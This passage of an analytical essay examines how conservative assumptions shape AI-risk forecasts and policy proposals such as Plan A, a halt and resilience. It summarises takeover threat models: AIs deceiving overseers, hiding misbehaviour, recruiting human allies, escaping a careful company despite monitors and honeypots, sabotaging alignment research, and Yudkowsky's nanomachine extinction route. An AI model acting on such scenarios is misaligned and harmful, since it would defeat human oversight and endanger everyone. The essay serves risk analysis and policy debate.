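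A factor of three is only about six months of growth, far less than the uncertainty in the inputs. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, another estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite, effective compute grows 22.5-fold a year and the ten-year total is over 3,000 times the rounded figure. If spending on chips stops growing, the total is about 3,000 times smaller than the rounded figure. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the true rate could be significantly larger or smaller, though they place tenfold growth at the lower end of published estimates. Rounding down makes their figure a little more cautious about speed, but growth could still be slower than tenfold a year.

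A second cautious approach is to assume weaker AI. Genewein and colleagues ask what would happen if today's AI became cheaper without becoming smarter. They assume that the computing cost of a given task falls fourfold a year, although the estimates they cite show prices recently falling by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. At the assumed rate, a job that now costs $1 billion would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that only the richest laboratories can pay for today, even without another breakthrough.

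People also call a demanding definition of superintelligence conservative because it gives a later date, but the choice of definition doesn't change how dangerous the systems are. In the invented example from the discussion of risk estimates, AI has a 50% chance of peaking at expert level, a 30% chance of peaking at modest ASI and a 20% chance of getting far beyond that. The risks of catastrophe in those three cases are 2%, 10% and 30%, which gives a total risk of 10%. If "superintelligence" includes modest ASI, it has a 50% chance of arriving and an average risk of 18%, so it contributes 9 of the 10 percentage points. If the word covers only the top level, the chance is 20% and the risk is 30%, so the contribution is 6 points. Someone who reported only "the risk from superintelligence" would therefore give a figure a third lower under the stricter definition, even though the total risk is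 still 10%.

| "Conservative" assumption | Chance of reaching a high level by a given date | Risk at that level | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower growth | Falls | Usually falls | Usually falls |
| Weaker AI | Falls | Stays the same | Falls if danger rises with capability |
| Higher bar for "superintelligence" | Falls for whatever the word now covers | Usually rises for whatever the word now covers | Stays the same |

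Slower growth usually lowers the risk, but not always, because a lab that slows down can also keep dangerous systems in use for longer, as in Gan's model.

### Danger without superintelligence

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. He assumes an AI that can do more or less any intellectual task that a person working remotely can do. He briefly describes the usual case, in which a vastly superhuman AI hacks computers, manipulates people and invents weapons, but his argument doesn't rely on it.

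His numbers come from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which uses the human brain to estimate how much computing power such an AI would need. Training the system takes far more computing power than running it, so if it arrives around 2036, its developer could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip, so Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

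Karnofsky argues that switching off the servers might not stop the AIs, because they could recruit human allies, through threats, deception or genuine promises, to rent servers for them. They could also use a company's machines for their own plans while appearing to do its work. He expects them to behave well most of the time, much as rebels avoid isolated attacks until they have a real chance of winning.

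Another objection is that many governments and companies would have AI, so no single system could dominate. He answers that a balance of power among AIs doesn't help people if the AIs cooperate. The relevant comparison is then between the combined strength of the AIs and that of humans.

This reply depends on the premise that AI systems "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". Karnofsky adopts it for the sake of argument and leaves the question of whether they would have this goal for later essays. He therefore combines a modest assumption about AI's intelligence with an extreme one about its goals.

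His number of copies isn't especially modest either. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5's copies are equivalent to 40 million people, roughly a tenth of his figure. His argument can still work with a tenth as many copies, since they would outnumber the US armed forces by more than ten to one. But they would equal at most 1% of the world's working-age population, so the AIs would depend more on growing in number before anyone noticed.

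To turn the argument into a risk estimate, we also need the probability that the AIs try. Suppose the 2% risk at expert level in the invented example comes from a 4% chance of a coordinated attempt and a 50% chance that it succeeds. If Karnofsky convinces the forecaster that an attempt would almost certainly succeed, the risk at that level doubles to 4%, but the total rises only from 10% to 11%. Karnofsky thinks that people who accept his argument should be worried even before they look into AI motives, because very few things could end civilisation if they tried. That is a good reason to investigate those motives, but we can't use it to estimate how likely an attempt is.

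### Yudkowsky's lower-bound model

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky uses "lower bound" in a different sense. In his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful intelligence would kill everyone, an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they form a tiny factory that builds more advanced nanomachines. These copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at once.

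He means that such an AI could do at least this much, and that a smarter one might well find something better. The model therefore gives a lower bound on what a very capable system could do. It gives a lower bound on total risk only when combined with the probability that somebody builds such a system and fails to control it.

Yudkowsky makes a cautious assumption about what counts as success. He says he would accept a powerful AI that carries out a useful superhuman task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The assumption is appropriate because a project that fails this standard would also fail any stricter one. Critics therefore can't dismiss his pessimism as a demand for perfect safety, and have to dispute his claim that developers are on course to fail even this standard.

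The nanomachines are less clearly a minimum. Yudkowsky relies on analyses of what nanotechnology could physically do, but an AI would also have to design the machines and get them to work, probably with few experiments. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* examines this scenario, drawing on a researcher's advice about the experimental side of building things molecule by molecule. If the route is infeasible, the minimum is lower than Yudkowsky thought. He notes that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and that this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2. This is a fair argument against setting limits too early, but predicting a protein's shape is much easier than designing a machine that copies itself in the open air.

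Refuting the claim about nanomachines could matter even if the AI had other options. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the post compares the case to a warning that a lone saboteur will sink a ship. If the person giving the warning always says the saboteur will blow up the boiler, and this turns out to be impossible, we have some reason to worry less about the saboteur.

How much ruling out one method lowers the risk depends on whether the other methods could fail for the same reason. Suppose an AI has five independent ways to defeat humanity, each with a 30% chance of working. The probability that at least one works is 83%, and ruling one out reduces it only to 76%. But if all five require the AI to build new technology with hardly any experiments, evidence that it can't do so counts against all of them.

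### A slow story with a careful company

The takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about Sable, an AI that escapes from a fictional company called Galvanic and eventually destroys humanity. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, among plausible scenarios". They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, so that it became superintelligent almost at once.

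They also made Galvanic more careful than they expect the most reckless real companies to be. It uses AI supervisors and honeypots, traps meant to tempt a misbehaving AI into revealing itself. According to *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, readers might otherwise think that Sable won only because the book was cynical about AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most reckless company matters most, since three responsible companies can't prevent a fourth from rushing ahead.

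Both choices make it harder for the AI to win. If Sable can win slowly against a careful company, then an AI that improves quickly at a careless company should be able to win too. This argument works as long as the rest of the story is accurate.

Some of the other choices favour Sable. It has long-term memory, thinks in strings of numbers instead of words, and runs as a single mind across 200,000 chips. In sixteen hours it has over a trillion thoughts, which would take a person about 14,000 years at one English word each. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes these as abilities that today's most powerful models lack. It is by AI in Context, a team that retold the story in a 40-minute video. The video's Sable is closer to a scaled-up version of present chatbots, with many separate copies that reason in words. AI in Context thinks more capable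 versions of existing technology might be enough for a risky scenario. If so, the book's Sable is stronger than it needs to be, but the video is also a story and can't establish that.

No other AI in the book is as smart as Sable, and Yudkowsky and Soares defend this assumption partly as realistic. Even if it is realistic, it is not conservative, because it removes an obvious source of help for the defenders.

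A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The story has to assume an answer to each, and making Sable slower doesn't correct for a wrong answer. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *Why did you pick this setup?*, where they write that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, not on the details of the story.

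### When the inference holds

In the invented example, a forecaster who doesn't trust any estimate of the risk from ASI far beyond the modest level could assign it the same 10% risk as modest ASI. The total risk is then 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10%, or 6%, compared with 10% under the example's original estimates. The 6% is a lower bound only if ASI far beyond the modest level is at least as risky as modest ASI.

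The difference between the true total and the floor is

P(top level) × (risk at the top level − risk at the middle level).

A conservative assumption that replaces the highest capability level with a lower one gives a lower bound on risk if the highest level is at least as dangerous as its replacement. The bound may not hold if the most capable systems mostly strengthen defence.

| True risk at the top level | True total risk | Is 6% a floor? |
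|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | Yes |
| 10% | 6% | Yes, exactly |
| 5% | 5% | No |
| 0% | 4% | No |

The lower bound here is at most two percentage points too high, because AI has only a 20% chance of reaching the top level and the risk there can't fall below zero. If that chance were 80%, the lower bound could be up to eight points too high. Replacing a level with a weaker one is therefore a safer simplification when AI is unlikely to reach the original level.

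A conservative assumption about capability can give a lower bound on risk even if risk doesn't rise with every increase in capability. If a forecaster replaces several high levels of capability with one lower level, the higher levels only have to be at least as dangerous as the lower one on average, weighted by how likely AI is to peak at each.

All the other inputs also have to be accurate or cautious. Suppose the true risks are 2%, 4% and 8%, so danger rises with capability, but the forecaster believes that modest ASI carries a 10% risk. Treating the top level as modest ASI then gives a total of 6%, when the true total is 3.8%. The estimate is too high because the exaggerated risk for modest ASI outweighs the cautious assumption about capability.

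Speed forecasts can fail in the same way. Kokotajlo and Lifland are cautious about hardware, but they also assume that a superhuman coder makes AI research five times as fast. The reviewer in Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* estimates 1.2 to 3 times as fast, because he thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments limits research more than a shortage of programmers does. Given two labs with 1,000 researchers each, he would bet on one with 6 million chips for research and about 33,000 automated coders over one with 5 million chips and 200,000 coders.

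In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, the step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher would take humans alone four years, but takes about five months with AI help. If we put his range into their formula, a starting speedup of three raises this to between six and seven months, and a speedup of 1.2 raises it to about a year, even if the later multipliers are as high as they think. New chips might recover some of that time, but not necessarily all of it. Assuming fixed hardware makes the forecast slower than it would be with growing hardware, but it doesn't show that the real takeoff will be at least that fast.

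### Does danger rise with capability?

More capability can only help a hostile AI, since it can do everything a weaker AI could and more. It also creates new problems for the people trying to control the AI. Yudkowsky argues that some dangers, such as an AI pretending to share its developers' aims, appear only in very capable systems. Fixes that worked on weaker AI may then fail, and if the failure kills everyone, nobody can try again. This is the main reason to expect the top level of capability to be the most dangerous.

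But a very capable AI might also help people. Buterin's case for stronger defenders relies partly on this, and Yudkowsky agrees that an obedient AI could be enormously useful. He thinks somebody will need a powerful AI to carry out a "pivotal act", one that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He is pessimistic because he thinks developers are not on course to make such an AI safe. Someone who thought developers would probably succeed could accept the rest of his argument and conclude that risk falls at the highest level of capability.

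The evidence for a balance between attack and defence is weaker. Genewein and colleagues note that cheaper and more available AI gives both attackers and defenders in cybersecurity a reason to use much more of it, which leaves open who benefits. The Inference Magazine reviewer doubts that AI will give any country a decisive advantage, because new weapons would have to contend with the existing balance of power and deterrence. But he is discussing rivalry between states, so his argument offers little reassurance if the AIs on both sides are misaligned and cooperate with each other.

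An AI has to pass through modest ASI to get far beyond it. The risk at the top level includes catastrophes on the way up, so even a perfect defender at the top can't remove the danger of getting there. It can reduce the total only by shortening the time people are exposed to less capable but dangerous systems. For example, 4 of the 10 percentage points of risk at modest ASI might come from first reaching it, and the other 6 from decades of living with such systems. If AI advanced quickly beyond that level and then protected everyone, the total risk on that path could be 5%.

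For the risk to be that low, developers would need to be very good at alignment, or defenders would need strong AI that they could trust. If a misaligned AI at the top level nearly always defeats humanity, and an AI at that level has a 20% chance of being misaligned, the risk is close to 20% however well everything else goes. A 5% risk would require the chance of misalignment to be no higher than about 5%. The lower bound can therefore fail, but few people who are seriously worried about alignment could consistently expect it to. Someone who thinks that misuse by people is the main danger, and that good AI will protect against it, could more naturally expect this.

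### Mistaking a floor for a best estimate

A valid lower bound can still mislead people who take it as the forecaster's best guess. In the invented example, someone who quotes 6% as the best guess leaves out 4 of the 10 percentage points of risk. Taking it as a maximum is worse, because that treats the cautious assumption as a guarantee that AI won't become more capable than assumed.

Karnofsky assumes human-level AI to show that a takeover doesn't require anything more, and he thinks many readers will already find the usual case about superintelligence convincing. His assumption is easy to misread as a prediction that AI will stay at human level, or as a claim that the danger he describes is the worst AI could do.

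To turn a conservative calculation into a best estimate, a forecaster has to add back what the calculation left out. Lifland, for example, raised the chance of a takeoff within three years above the figure from the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production. But he also moved his median for full coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. His corrections made takeoff faster but delayed its start, so a model that underestimates the speed of takeoff may also put its start too early, and one that puts the start too late may overestimate the speed.

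### Mistaking a scenario for a bound

A detailed story can't be a bound, because it describes only one of many ways events could go. *AI 2027* causes some confusion here because one of its writers described it as "a conservative position where the trends don't change, nobody does an insane thing". The Inference Magazine reviewer, who quotes this description, asks how people can consider themselves conservative while believing that an AI takeover could end the world within a few years.

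The quoted remark is about surprises. A story in which trends continue and nobody does anything outrageous is cautious because it doesn't rely on strange events, but it is not necessarily cautious about speed or danger. Lifland told AXRP that the group wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, though some details were still unlikely. He recalled putting the probability that the AI would develop the specific goals it has in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%.

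Leaving out surprises also makes the story less realistic. Lifland gives the example of a very strange event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely outcome for each month would never include it, but the chance that it happens at least once in the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027 is about 60%. He thinks the group probably put too few such events in the story.

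Surprises tend to delay AI by more than they speed it up. If something should take two and a half years, a breakthrough can save at most two and a half years, whereas a war that stops chip production or a strict new law could delay it by decades. Suppose there are five possible disruptions, each with an independent 15% chance of causing a long delay. The probability that none of them happens is only 44%. A forecast that assumes no disruptions would therefore give the most likely date, but the real date would be later in more than half of cases.

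The reviewer is therefore right that the date in *AI 2027* isn't conservative. He calls a superhuman coder by March 2027 an aggressive assumption and thinks one could arrive any time from 2027 to 2035. But an early date doesn't make the scenario an upper bound on speed or risk. AI could improve faster than in the scenario, or cause a catastrophe in a way the scenario doesn't mention.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II* that the Sable story "isn't a prediction" and that it doesn't take many plausible choices to make a particular path very unlikely. If a story makes ten independent choices that are each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

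*Why did you pick this setup?* argues that the ending is easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to it. One of its alternative scenarios has no breakthrough. AI spreads gradually through the economy, and people patch its faults as they appear, until AIs acting together could push humanity aside. This is close to the situation Karnofsky describes.

If nearly all paths end in disaster, the risk is high even though each path is improbable. But a few stories can't show that nearly all paths end this way, because their writers choose which paths to describe. Yudkowsky and Soares invite unconvinced readers to write their own stories, and say that in hopeful ones AI tends to be unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. Checking for these flaws is a useful test of a story's assumptions, though readers who disagree about how hard alignment is will also disagree about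 which stories are unrealistic.

### How cautious forecasts have fared

Several forecasts that once seemed bold now look too slow. Cotra's 2020 report, the source of Karnofsky's numbers, gave a median date of 2050. Davidson's 2023 model, with the settings he chose, gave 2040 for AGI. According to the AI Futures Project, both computing power and algorithms have since grown faster than he expected, and with newer data the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The new dates could also be wrong, but researchers can measure progress in computing power and algorithms, and on those inputs Davidson was too cautious.

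Surveys of AI researchers have moved in the same direction. The median date for HLMI was five years earlier in the latest AI Impacts survey than in the one before. Yudkowsky and Soares also recall experts who said in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, that AI wouldn't master human language any time soon. That is weaker evidence, since it is easy to find a bad prediction afterwards.

Other forecasts were too early. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions. The model it published with *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, and its December 2025 model gave 2032. Most of the change came from better modelling of how much AI speeds up research before fully automating it, and less from new evidence about AI. During 2026 the group moved its dates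 earlier, until it thought that an AI able to replace a company's researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

These reversals show how hard it is to tell at the time which assumptions are cautious. When the group published *AI 2027*, its model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland chose 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. In December 2025 he was glad he had, because 2030 looked more accurate. By the end of 2026, the group's expectations suggested that the earlier date had been closer.

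Revenue forecasts have been easier to check. The Inference Magazine reviewer objected that *AI 2027* had its leading company earning $120 billion by the second quarter of 2027, whereas OpenAI expected to reach $125 billion only in 2029. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project cited data that put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion and growing roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, this revenue would pass $120 billion in the spring of 2027, almost exactly when it does in the scenario. The trend may not last, but the newer data are quite close to what the reviewer considered a reckless assumption.

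All of these forecasts concern dates or the inputs to AI progress. Nobody has a comparable record of how dangerous AI is at a given level of capability, because no AI has yet reached the levels that matter most. Forecasters can use years of data to check whether an assumed growth rate is conservative, but they have only arguments to support calling a 10% risk from modest ASI conservative.

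## How the assumed level of capability changes policy recommendations

In the earlier invented example, the forecaster's best estimate of the total risk of an AI catastrophe was 10%, and 6% was a cautious floor. Suppose a policy would halve the total risk, but the lost growth and freedom would be as bad as 4 percentage points of that risk. The policy is worth adopting if the total risk is 10%, because it removes 5 points, but not if the total is 6%, because it removes only 3. A government that mistook the floor for the best estimate would therefore reject a policy it should adopt.

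A government could also make the opposite mistake and plan only for the most extreme level of capability. In the example, AI far beyond modest ASI carries a 30% risk. A government that assumed this level would expect the policy to reduce risk by 15 points, and would adopt it even if its downsides were equivalent to 9 points. But AI has only a 20% chance of getting that far, and the policy reduces risk by just 5 points on average across all three levels, so the result would be a net loss equivalent to 4 points. The government might also choose the wrong protection, because 4 of the 10 points of risk come from less capable systems.

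Most of the main proposals for superintelligence try to buy time, and they differ enormously in how much.

### A few months or a few years

In the *AI 2027* ending where people keep control, an employee leaks a memo about warning signs in the company's AI, and the committee in charge votes to slow down. Lifland told AXRP that China has stolen the company's model by then and is only a few months behind, so the slowdown can't last much longer than that. If researchers need two years to make AI safe, the company either loses its lead or goes ahead with an unsafe system.

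Kokotajlo thinks a few months of alignment research probably aren't enough. In a July 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he said that a misaligned AI could hide its failures until it was too late to fix them, so developers can't rely on trial and error. He expects they would have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart training with a different design. If only humans did the research, he thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough. He finds it plausible that a few years would be enough if a billion trustworthy, human-level AIs did it, thinking 100 times as fast as humans.

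The value of a delay depends on how capable AI is while the delay lasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect superhuman AI researchers to speed up software research 25-fold. If safety research sped up as much, a three-month pause at that level would be worth about six years of human work. If AI only doubled the pace, the same pause would be worth six months. But the AI that speeds up research the most is also the best placed to sabotage it, and if it does, the extra work would be worthless.

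In a September 2026 essay, Amodei asks for an extra year or two. Three months earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He wrote that AI had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. An extra year or two would be valuable if governments and safety researchers could do most of what they need to do in that time. It would be too short if Kokotajlo is right about how hard alignment is, and hardly necessary if AI progress is about to slow down anyway.

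### Plan A

The AI Futures Project recommends a much longer delay. Its *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a scenario in which the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this strategy Plan A and describes it as what should happen, not what will. The Planned Obsolescence blog post *Total research transparency would be nice* summarizes Plan A as an arms control deal that would let both countries become confident that their systems are safe without worrying that the other is racing ahead.

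The agreement starts by controlling AI chips. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) explains that only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so the two governments can restrict new chips to licensed buyers. They track down existing chips by checking sales records and looking for giant data centres, and the AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them. All of these chips go into data centres that the other country's inspectors can audit. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but could be ready in one or two years.

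Companies also have to publish their research. Kokotajlo told Axios in *First look* that they should reveal "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained AI). Outsiders could then check a company's safety work, and no company would gain much by racing ahead in secret.

The two countries then set a shared ceiling on capability and raise it together. Most of the progress comes from more computing power, while an international consortium decides which new algorithms are too dangerous to use. In the mid-2030s, they pause the ceiling at TED-AI, the level of top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to align something smarter. A separate limit on computing power, with tradable permits, keeps each economy from more than doubling in a year. Even with this limit, only 8% of Americans in the scenario have paid work by 2036 or 2037.

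During the pause, up to billions of expert-level AIs work on alignment. People don't have to trust them completely, because the AIs run in sealed data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything they do.

The deal must also be reversible. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so if the agreement collapsed, a new race would go much faster than the old one. Under the deal, the United States therefore builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's. The chips also stop working unless the other side regularly authorises them. The AI Futures Project calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction.

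Plan A avoids a longer pause because that would have dangers of its own. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project expects a country could reach superintelligence in somewhat over a decade with the 1.5% of chips that inspectors hadn't found. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let small groups train dangerous AI. The assumed speed of a takeoff on scarce hardware therefore limits how long the deal can safely last. If hidden chips were enough to reach superintelligence in three years, a ten-year plan would fail.

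### What could undo Plan A

Plan A holds AI for years at about the level of Amodei's "country of geniuses", which he thinks might well be able to take over the world. The plan assumes that locks, monitoring and slow connections can control such systems, although they couldn't control a superintelligence. The pause helps only if control works nearly all the time. Over five years, a 0.1% monthly risk of losing control adds up to about 6%, and a 1% monthly risk to about 45%.

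Kokotajlo himself puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A goes ahead. That is a large improvement for someone who expects disaster by default. For the forecaster in the invented example, who puts the total risk at 10% without any policy, a 15% risk would be worse than doing nothing. (Someone that optimistic about the default would probably also give Plan A a lower figure than Kokotajlo does.)

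Tom Davidson makes the most important objection to Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The plan pauses software progress but lets computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year with the original amount of computing power would therefore take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

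Davidson thinks this matters little to someone who is already almost certain of extinction. But shortages of computing power might have prevented a software explosion by default, with an extinction risk of perhaps 10%. In that case, Plan A, which is designed for a fast takeoff, could cause one by building up the chips that make a software explosion possible.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this affects the decision. Two people both think Plan A would reduce the risk to 3% if it held.

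| | Risk without Plan A | Risk if Plan A collapses | Plan A lowers the risk if its chance of collapse is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a slow takeoff | 10% | 50% | 15% |
| Expects a fast takeoff | 75% | 90% | 83% |

Someone who expects a fast takeoff should support the plan even if it will probably fail, while someone who doesn't should support it only if it is very likely to hold, even before considering its economic and political drawbacks.

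Davidson doubts that the threat of destroying data centres would keep the United States and China to Plan A. If the United States cheated, China would have to detect this within days and then decide whether to act. If it struck, both countries would lose their data centres. The chip factories and robots would also have to be destroyed, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. By then, all this would make up most of the physical economy. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking, but Plan A needs each side to attack a cheater despite that fear. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between governments over what to prohibit, although each could cripple the other's economy.

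As an alternative, Davidson suggests stopping the growth of computing power and letting software improve slowly. This leaves less room for a sudden intelligence explosion. The serious drawback is that software progress may require designs that people find harder to monitor, whereas extra computing power can make AI more capable while it still reasons in readable words. He isn't sure which approach is safer. He would start with software because governments could easily allow more chips later, but would struggle to destroy valuable data centres once they existed.

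### "Selective optimism"

The AI Futures Project paid Richard Ngo to criticise drafts of the scenario, and he published his remaining objections in the essay *Selective Optimism*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answers it point by point in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

Ngo first objects that *AI 2040* mixes forecast and recommendation, so readers can't tell whether its authors want people to hand power to AI in 2040 or merely consider this the best plausible outcome. In the scenario, experts begin to trust AIs in 2039 and hand over control a year later. Ngo thinks this is far too little time for most people to understand the handover and consent to it. He advised removing all dates after the deal, since the pace should depend on how alignment research goes and what citizens vote for. Zvi agrees that a slower handover would be better and says the authors would prefer one too. But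 he thinks a story like this needs dates, and that critics would have ridiculed a version without them.

Ngo also objects to the assumption that the United States and China will race. He expects AI to cause so much political conflict at home that both governments become cautious, and he fears that describing the situation as a race makes one more likely. Zvi dislikes the word "race" too, but replies that people in Washington already think this way. Kokotajlo has moved some way towards Ngo's position, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this would slow both countries, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress.

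The third objection concerns takeoff. Ngo argues that AI's test scores have risen very fast while its effects on the world, apart from AI companies' revenues, have been underwhelming. He suspects that smart systems may be bad at combining their work into lasting progress, much as psychology has employed many brilliant people without advancing steadily. He expects that in 10 to 20 years, control over AI will matter about as much as control over the American or Chinese military does today. That would be a rapid change, but much less than world domination.

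Kokotajlo denies that his group accepted fast takeoff uncritically. He points to his record of forecasts and says that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted. He also argues that using AI to speed up AI research is itself an effect on the world, and probably the most important one. Zvi thinks AI could spread through the economy much more slowly than in the scenario without changing the recommendation.

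Zvi's reply works if the gap exists because businesses are slow to adopt AI, since a company could still build a superintelligence while most offices changed little. But if the gap exists because tests overstate how capable AI is, superintelligence is also further away, and a plan built around its arrival in 2030 is much less justified. Ngo considers both explanations and doesn't claim to know which is right.

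Supporters of Plan A accept that the case for it depends on how capable AI is assumed to become. Astral Codex Ten concedes that if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, the whole argument is wrong. Zvi goes further, saying that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan. He quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who sees a wide gap between people who think superintelligence implies "near-omnipotence" and people like himself who don't. The two groups disagree about how much power cognitive ability brings, so an earlier or later date for superintelligence wouldn't settle the question.

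### A halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. Its researchers acknowledge that this would give up useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think having no agreement would be worse.

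In comments that Zvi quotes, Soares calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts that Plan A would work. He expects people working with AIs on alignment to converge on wrong answers and go ahead anyway. He thinks the plan's main benefit is that it might produce evidence alarming enough to make world leaders switch to a full halt.

The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a halt. In a passage quoted by *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, it says a halt is better if the agreement would be stable and making AI more capable early on wouldn't do much for safety, while Plan A is better if the agreement is fragile and expert-level AI can safely help. The group thinks even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, leading to another dangerous race.

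The case for a halt depends heavily on how long the halt can last. To use invented rates, an agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 40% chance of collapsing within 10 years and a 79% chance within 30. At 1% a year, these figures fall to 10% and 26%. Someone who thinks alignment will take 30 years has good reason to choose a halt if they expect the lower rate, but at the higher rate the halt would probably end before the work was finished.

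The case for a halt would also weaken if researchers could reliably check the alignment work of expert-level AIs, because a halt would then give up an enormous amount of useful work. If present methods couldn't lead to superintelligence, a halt would have mostly downsides.

### Resilience and defence

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from many kinds of harm without having to predict which will occur. Since they expect AI to spread slowly, they think institutions would have time to learn from early failures. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, partly because such measures concentrate power.

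In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement, after which arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter. If that happened, institutions that need a decade to adapt would be far too slow. Resilience would still reduce the damage from weaker systems, but it would no longer be enough as a main strategy.

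Buterin says he doesn't know which of these worlds we live in. In remarks quoted by Zvi, he writes that he would oppose *AI 2040* if he were confident that AI was normal technology, and would be closer to supporting it if he were confident that superintelligence would arrive by default in 2030. He therefore promotes measures he thinks are worthwhile either way, such as software with mathematical proofs of security, better protection against pandemics, and reliable supplies of food and other basic resources.

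Buterin's measures are a sensible response to uncertainty, since at worst they fund things people need anyway. But measures that are worth funding under either assumption about capability may be sufficient under only one. Kokotajlo agrees that defence is preferable when it's possible, but notes that society relies on police to catch murderers because giving everybody body armour wouldn't be feasible. Similarly, he thinks that the strongest AIs have to be trustworthy, and that people can't simply be armoured against them. The case for Plan A would be much weaker if defenders could keep up without trustworthy superintelligence of their own. If they can't, Buterin's measures only supplement a slowdown.

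| Recommendation | Delay | Assumptions it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | A few months | Researchers can make AI safe in that time |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A year or two | Most of the necessary safety and political work fits into that time |
| Plan A | About ten years | A fast takeoff is likely by default, people can control expert-level AI, and the deal holds |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Until safe methods exist | Present methods could lead to uncontrollable superintelligence, and countries can sustain a halt |
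| Narayanan and Kapoor | None | Institutions adapt as fast as AI gains power |
| Buterin | None from the defences alone | Defenders can keep up with the strongest AI |

### Waiting for a trigger

Instead of relying on a forecast, a government or company could agree in advance to act once AI passes a measured threshold. Anthropic, for example, uses a sustained twofold acceleration of AI research as a marker. (By METR's estimate, the company is at about that pace already.)

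A trigger can increase the net benefit of the policy at the start of this section. Adopting the policy immediately reduces risk by 5 points but has drawbacks equivalent to 4 points, for a net benefit of 1 point. Suppose the government instead waits and adopts it only if AI gets beyond expert level, which has a 50% chance of happening. Those cases account for 9 of the 10 points of risk, so the policy still reduces risk by 4.5 points. Its drawbacks occur in only half of all cases, so they average 2 points, and the net benefit rises to 2.5 points.

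That calculation assumes that the policy works as well late as it does early. If a delayed policy removes only a third of the remaining risk instead of half, it saves 3 points for an average cost of 2, and waiting no longer has an advantage. If it removes only a quarter, the net gain falls to 0.25 points, and the government should have acted at once.

Whether a late response still works depends on the growth path. Suppose it takes six months to confirm that research has doubled in speed and another six months to respond. The table shows how much happens in that year if research keeps speeding up at a steady rate.

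| The pace of research doubles every | Pace when the response begins | Progress made in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 4 times the old pace | 3 years' worth |
| Three months | 32 times the old pace | 11 years' worth |

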